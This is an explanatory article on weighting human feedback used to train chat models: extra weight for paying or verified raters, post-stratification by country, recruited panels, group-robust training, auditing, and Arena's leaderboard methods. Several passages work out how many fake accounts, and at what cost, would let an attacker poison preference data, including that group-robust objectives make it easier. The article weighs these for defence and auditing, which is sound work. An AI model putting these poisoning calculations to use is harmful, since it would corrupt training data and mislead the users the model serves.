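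For a general chat model that should represent all its users equally, a small step is the most defensible of the three. The developer can set its size by deciding how far the weight may shift any result. If the limit is 1 percentage point, payers' influence can rise from 8% to 28% on subjects where payers and free users differ by up to 5 points, which allows a weight of about 4.5. On subjects where they differ by 20 points, it can rise only to 13%, which allows about 1.7. The weight should also stay below the ratio of a paid fake account's cost to a free one's, because a higher weight would give attackers a cheaper way to influence the model while also giving payers more influence.

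A weight of 1.7 doesn't achieve much. It raises the number of fakes needed to cancel A's lead from 132 to 160 when 75% of payers prefer A, and lowers it from 68 to 51 when 35% do. On subjects that divide payers and free users, such as politics or religion, a developer would do better to count everyone equally and rely on limits per account and on detecting fakes. Where the groups roughly agree, the larger weight of 4.5 is safer. If 55% of free users and 60% of payers prefer A, it raises the number of fakes needed from 108 to 164. If only 50% of payers prefer A, the number stays at 92.

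None of these weights protects an obscure factual claim that hardly any honest user has rated. For such claims, the developer should leave users' ratings out of training and check the facts another way.

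## Correcting the skew and checking the result

Even a small extra weight for paying or verified users shifts influence towards places where people can easily pay or enrol. A developer can correct this with a second weight based on each rater's group. Survey researchers call this post-stratification.

### Post-stratification step by step

Suppose a developer wants to represent all its users, and 40% of them live in poorer countries. People there make up only 10% of verified raters. The developer divides the raters into groups whose true sizes it knows, and gives everyone in a group the weight

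$$w = \frac{\text{group's share of the target population}}{\text{group's share of the raters}}$$

Raters in poorer countries get a weight of 0.40/0.10, or 4. The others get 0.60/0.90, or about 0.67. If 10,000 people leave one rating each, the 1,000 from poorer countries have a total weight of 4,000 and the other 9,000 have 6,000, which restores the poorer countries' 40% share.

The correction works only if the developer weights the feedback to match the right population. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed AI users and weighted their responses to match all AI users instead of all adults. AI use rises with education and falls with age, so matching the general population would have made the sample less representative of AI users.

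A developer that also gives payers extra weight should apply that weight first and then calculate the country weights from the weighted totals. Suppose payers' ratings count five times, and 2% of raters in poorer countries pay, compared with 12% elsewhere. If the developer multiplies the two weights instead, the poorer countries' share of influence falls from 40% to 33%.

Unequal weights also make the result less precise. The statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted ratings that would give the same precision:

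$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{10{,}000^2}{1{,}000 \times 4^2 + 9{,}000 \times (2/3)^2} = 5{,}000$$

The 10,000 ratings are therefore only as informative as 5,000 equally weighted ones. On a question that splits people evenly, the margin of error grows from 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points. The increase hardly matters in a pool of millions. But if a narrow subject has only 100 ratings, about ten people in poorer countries would carry 40% of the weight.

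One person's weight can affect a national poll. In 2016, a tracking poll by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times gave a 19-year-old Black Trump supporter from Illinois up to 30 times the average weight. According to a New York Times analysis quoted in Techdirt's *How One Young Black Man Supporting Trump Massively Skews The LA Times* (2016), he could improve Trump's margin by one point in a poll of about 3,000 people. The Los Angeles Times' *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages* (2016) states that weighting did not fully explain why the poll favoured Trump.

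### The reward for posing as a scarce group

That young man was presumably giving his real opinion, but an attacker could seek out such a position. In the example, a fake account that passes as a user in a poorer country has a weight of 4, six times that of a fake account elsewhere. It may also be cheaper. If verified accounts rent for $2 in poorer countries and $5 elsewhere, the attacker pays $0.50 per unit of weight in the first group and $7.50 in the second.

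The advantage shrinks as fakes accumulate if the developer recalculates the weights for each round of training. The poorer countries' total stays at 40%, so 1,000 fakes there would take half of it, or 20% of all influence, while 1,000 fakes in the other group would get 6%. But honest raters in poorer countries would lose half the influence that the correction was meant to give them.

Opt-in online polls, which anyone can join for a small reward, have a similar problem. In February 2022, Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked people in such a poll whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share is close to zero, but 24% of those who said they were Hispanic answered yes, compared with 2% of everyone else.

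In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) suggests that people who answer only for the reward may claim to be young or Hispanic because researchers want more respondents from these groups. Or they may say yes to everything, including a question about Hispanic ethnicity. The polls therefore don't show how many people choose a group strategically.

Such impostors can misrepresent the group they claim to belong to. In an opt-in poll from December 2023, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked the same question of a randomly recruited panel, only 3% did. A developer that gave extra weight to ratings from an underrepresented group could likewise train its model on opinions that few real members hold.

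The developer can make impersonation less rewarding by capping the weight. The table shows the effect of capping the weight for poorer countries at 2 while keeping the others' weight at 0.67.

| Rule | Poorer countries' influence share | Effective size of 10,000 ratings | Value of a fake there, compared with elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10% | 10,000 | The same |
| Weight capped at 2 | 25% | 8,000 | 3 times |
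| Full correction | 40% | 5,000 | 6 times |

The cap halves the attacker's advantage but also halves the correction. The developer could instead ask for stronger proof of residence from people in poorer countries, but that would put an extra burden on the people it is trying to include.

### What reweighting cannot repair

If a group has no raters, there is nothing to reweight. The developer can combine the group with a similar one, such as a neighbouring country, but this assumes that both groups want the same things.

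Having a language model imitate the missing people is not a reliable substitute for their feedback. *Population Fidelity* (2026) tested how well models predict demographic groups' survey answers, and compared them with a simple method that predicts the overall average for every group. The models captured some of the differences between groups in 134 of 164 tests, but were more accurate than the simple method in only seven.

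People who enrol may also differ from others in the same country, which is harder to notice. Suppose 5% of users in poorer countries are verified, and 60% of these prefer answer A, compared with 45% of unverified users there. Elsewhere, half of both groups prefer A. The true figure for all users is about 48%. An unweighted count of verified raters gives 51%, and post-stratification gives 54%. The correction doubles the error because it gives more weight to a few people who don't represent other users in their countries.

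Mercer's study tested whether people who agree to be identified are better respondents. The researchers asked 11,114 US adults in an opt-in survey for their names and addresses, to look them up in a commercial database of registered voters. About half agreed, and the researchers matched 36% of the full sample. They then reweighted the matched respondents to reflect the adult population by age, education, race and other characteristics.

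Keeping only respondents whose details matched a real voter made the data worse. Careless respondents tend to pick whichever answer comes first, and the average size of this effect across 13 questions grew from 7 to 9 percentage points. When the researchers instead removed people who gave impossible answers, such as having visited the International Space Station, the effect fell to 3 points. Matching had removed many careful respondents who declined to give their details. Only 3% of those who declined said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, a sign of careless answering, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Matching also kept some bogus respondents whose details matched a real voter, though perhaps not themselves.

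A typed name and address is much weaker evidence of identity than a passport and a selfie, so an identity check for a chat model may not backfire in the same way. But the study gives a developer reason to doubt that people who agree to identify themselves leave more honest feedback.

The survey also shows how errors can cancel out. Before any screening, it had Trump and Kamala Harris tied in the 2024 election, which Trump won by about 2 points. All three screening methods moved the result further from the truth, giving Harris a lead of 3 to 7 points. The honest respondents had leaned towards Harris, but the bogus ones had hidden this by mostly claiming to have voted for Trump. An auditor who judged the methods only by how close their results came to the actual vote would have rejected all three.

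### Making the credential easier to get

A developer can reduce the need for large weights by helping more people enrol. For example, the developer could pay an issuer to offer several free routes to the same credential, such as a passport scan, an appointment at a post office or a letter from a local clinic. If the issuer checks every newcomer against one register, someone who uses two routes still gets only one vote. Separate issuers can't ensure this.

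If these routes raised poorer countries' share of verified raters from 10% to 25%, the weight on each of those raters would fall from 4 to 1.6, and the weight on each of the others would rise to 0.8. The effective sample size would be about 8,900, and a fake rater in a poorer country would have only twice the influence of one elsewhere. Poorer countries would still have 40% of the total influence, so if the developer can recruit these raters, doing so is better than capping the weights.

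An attacker would need to get through only the easiest route, and a corrupt clinic could sell letters. Free routes also don't help people who are unwilling to enrol. In Mercer's study, half the respondents refused to give their name and address, even though doing so was free.

### Asking a recruited panel

A developer can invite users at random to give feedback instead of weighting the feedback of whoever clicks. An attacker then can't volunteer accounts or gain influence by rating more often. Suppose ChatGPT's developer did this, and one honest user in 20 accepted while every fake account did. An attacker would need about 600,000 of the service's 1.2 billion weekly accounts to make up 1% of the panel. In a country with only 100,000 users, about 50 accounts would be enough to take 1% of that country's places, so the developer would still need to look for fakes there.

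AI companies have already used recruited panels to help write rules for their models. For Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project in 2023, about 1,000 US adults proposed 1,127 statements about how a model should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The project team condensed the results into 75 principles.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar project, for which the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. On average, participants agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked the answers according to OpenAI's written rules. OpenAI adopted some changes based on the disagreements and rejected or postponed others.

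Recruiting a panel doesn't automatically make it representative. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, although almost 90% of ChatGPT's users live outside the US and Canada, and everyone had to be able to read English. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether its final proposals reflected their views.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, compared training on a representative panel with reweighting everyone's feedback. They used the PRISM dataset of conversations and ratings, with US adults as the target population. They trained one version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on all 57,750 comparisons by 1,394 people. A second version used the same comparisons, with more weight on those by people from underrepresented groups. A third used only the comparisons by 145 people, chosen by lottery to match the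 US population on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion.

An AI judge, GPT-5.2, then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed Anthropic's 75 principles. The panel version beat the unweighted version in 61.8% of comparisons, while the reweighted version beat the unweighted version in only 52.0%. A version that learned from 230 PRISM participants selected to represent the US came second overall.

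The size of the panel's advantage is surprising. Sana and colleagues prove that reweighting has the same training objective as the average of many such panels, so representation alone can't explain why one panel did so much better. They trained on a single panel, and another draw might have done better or worse. Each of the panel's comparisons also appeared in training about 20 times, versus twice for the full dataset, but the models ranked in the same order when the researchers shortened the panel's training to compensate.

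Even the reweighted version's small gain may not come from its demographic weights, because that version also counted each person equally, as the panel version did. The unweighted version gave more influence to people with more comparisons. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members took part from the US, and no Americans judged the final answers. The experiment is therefore a reason to try a panel, but weak evidence that panels are generally better than reweighting.

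Cost should not be a major obstacle. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow paid participants £9 an hour to compare chat models. At that rate, 10,000 people working for 20 minutes each would earn £30,000 in total. But paid participants may ask for different things than they would in private, and may not know whether an answer about an obscure subject is true.

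### Protecting the group the model serves worst

Ordinary training reduces the average error across all ratings, so it can neglect a small group. A group-robust method instead reduces the error of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and $L_g$ is the average error for group $g$. After each step, the training program measures every group's error and gives more weight in the next step to the group with the highest error. This can help a group whose preferences differ from the majority's, and the developer doesn't need to know how large each group is in the target population.

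But the group-robust formula can also make an attack much easier. Suppose 1,000 honest people fall into groups of 900 and 100, and 60% of each group prefer answer A. If every account counts equally, an attacker needs 200 fake accounts to produce a tie. With the group-robust formula, 20 fake accounts in the smaller group are enough. They split that group 60 to 60, so any prediction other than a tie would increase the highest group error. Careless ratings cause a similar problem. They are hard to predict, so the method gives more weight to groups that contain many of them.

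*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) instead uses a separate reward model for each country. It also uses PRISM, and filters and weights each country's data with the scores of a general reward model. This improved results on the overall test set while limiting the influence of skewed local preferences. The paper also measures how much each population gains at the expense of overall performance, which a developer should check before adopting any such method. With separate models, countries don't have to compromise on one set of answers, but an attacker needs to outvote only one country's raters.

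### Using verified feedback only as a check

A developer could train on everyone's feedback without giving verified users extra weight, and compare verified users' ratings with the full set to look for signs of manipulation. If 46% of all raters but 60% of verified raters prefer an answer, the developer would investigate the ratings on that subject before using them.

About 200 verified ratings on a subject would be enough to detect such a gap, because the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. Obscure subjects rarely have that many, so the check would miss the campaigns cheapest to run. The gap could also reflect an honest difference between verified and other users. Inviting a random sample of users to judge the same answers would help distinguish a campaign from an honest difference.

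The developer shouldn't automatically adjust the model to match verified users' ratings, because that would give those users the extra influence the method is meant to avoid. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) studies how to weight mixed preference data so that a reward model performs well on a chosen target dataset. For such a method, a representative panel's ratings would be a better target than verified users' ratings.

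For a general chat model, a randomly invited panel is the best of these alternatives for questions of taste, because it limits fakes and includes people without credentials. Ordinary feedback would still help find problems the panel never encounters.

### Four tests for an auditor

Whatever method the developer chooses, an auditor should test both its protection against fakes and its effect on honest users.

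| Test | Sign of failure | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Influence shares by plan and country | A share falls outside limits that the developer set in advance | Very little, unless the developer publishes the shares |
| Price of an attack | A campaign costs less than it could earn the attacker | The price of accounts, but not which ratings count |
| Models trained with and without the weight | The weight doesn't reduce the effect of planted ratings, or a group prefers the unweighted model | The general method, using open models and public data |
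| Satisfaction of free, paying and logged-out users | The average rises while one group's satisfaction falls | Differences between public versions of the model |

For the first test, the auditor adds up each group's weights after all caps and filters are applied. The auditor should also break down each group's share by subject, since a group with 8% of the total weight could have half the influence on medical questions.

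To estimate the cost of an attack, the auditor opens a small number of accounts through each available route, with the developer's permission, and rates answers on a harmless invented subject. Suppose 50 subscriptions cost $1,000, each has a weight of 4, and the developer's filters catch 20 of them. The other 30 have a total weight of 120, so each unit of weight costs about $8.30. The auditor should repeat this in countries with large correction weights, because an attack may be cheapest there. Buying stolen accounts would fund criminals, so the auditor should use sellers' advertised prices for those. The developer must remove the test ratings before training a public model.

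For the third test, the developer trains four private models. It trains two on the same real feedback, one with the weight and one without, and the other two in the same way but with planted ratings added. Comparing how much the planted ratings change the model with and without the weight shows how much protection the weight gives. People from each group then compare the first two models' answers without knowing which is which. About 10,000 independent judgments per group are enough to detect a preference as slight as 52% to 48%. The developer should repeat the training several times, because two models trained on the same data can differ by chance.

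For the fourth test, the developer randomly assigns free, paying and logged-out users to the weighted or unweighted model. Since so few people rate answers, it should also ask a random sample of users whether the answer helped. It should compare the two models within each group, because free and paying users may ask about different things.

Breaking the results down by plan may still hide differences between other groups. Petrova and colleagues, who work for the study site Prolific, had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One of Mistral's models came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) also argues against relying on one overall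 ranking and fits 389 separate rankings to people's votes.

### What Arena publishes

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, shows what a feedback system can disclose. Its votes rank models instead of directly training them, though it shares some conversation data with developers to help improve their models. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data so anyone can audit the leaderboard.

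Arena has changed its method several times since July 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. That month, it began discarding many votes on very common prompts, which removed about 10% of all votes. It also began giving less weight to comparisons between models that appear often. In September 2025, it began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. In May 2026, it corrected for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left in some comparisons.

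None of these weights depends on who the voter is. The changelog doesn't mention voters' countries, whether they pay for AI products, or any identity check (its entry on "identity leaks" concerns prompts that try to reveal which model is answering). Arena also doesn't disclose how many votes the filter for unusual patterns removes, or how often it removes honest people's votes.

Arena's *FAQ* describes the voters as a diverse global community but gives no breakdown. It invites people to vote as often as they like, claiming that this makes the leaderboard more representative. More votes make a ranking more precise, but if they come from the same enthusiasts, they don't make it more representative. In early 2026, when the site was called LMArena, its FAQ stated that votes were not connected to personally identifiable information. The current FAQ instead promises to remove identifying details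 from any data that Arena shares.

An outsider can therefore rerun Arena's ranking on the published votes, but can't tell how many people cast them or correct for who those people were. Even a small project can provide some of this information. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) describes a Danish voting site that asked volunteers for optional demographic details. Their answers suggested that the site's voters were disproportionately young, male AI professionals.

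Publishing individual responses allows a much stronger check. The university behind the 2016 tracking poll released its detailed data, and the analyst Ernie Tedeschi reweighted it using census figures. His result was closer to the average of other polls, according to the Princeton Election Consortium's *The Virtues of the L.A. Times Poll*. Chat developers can't safely do the same with rated conversations, which may reveal who wrote them. After each round of training, they could publish influence shares by plan and large region, along with the number of ratings their filters removed. They could also give an independent auditor confidential access to the underlying records. If they published the exact weights in advance, attackers would know which group to join.
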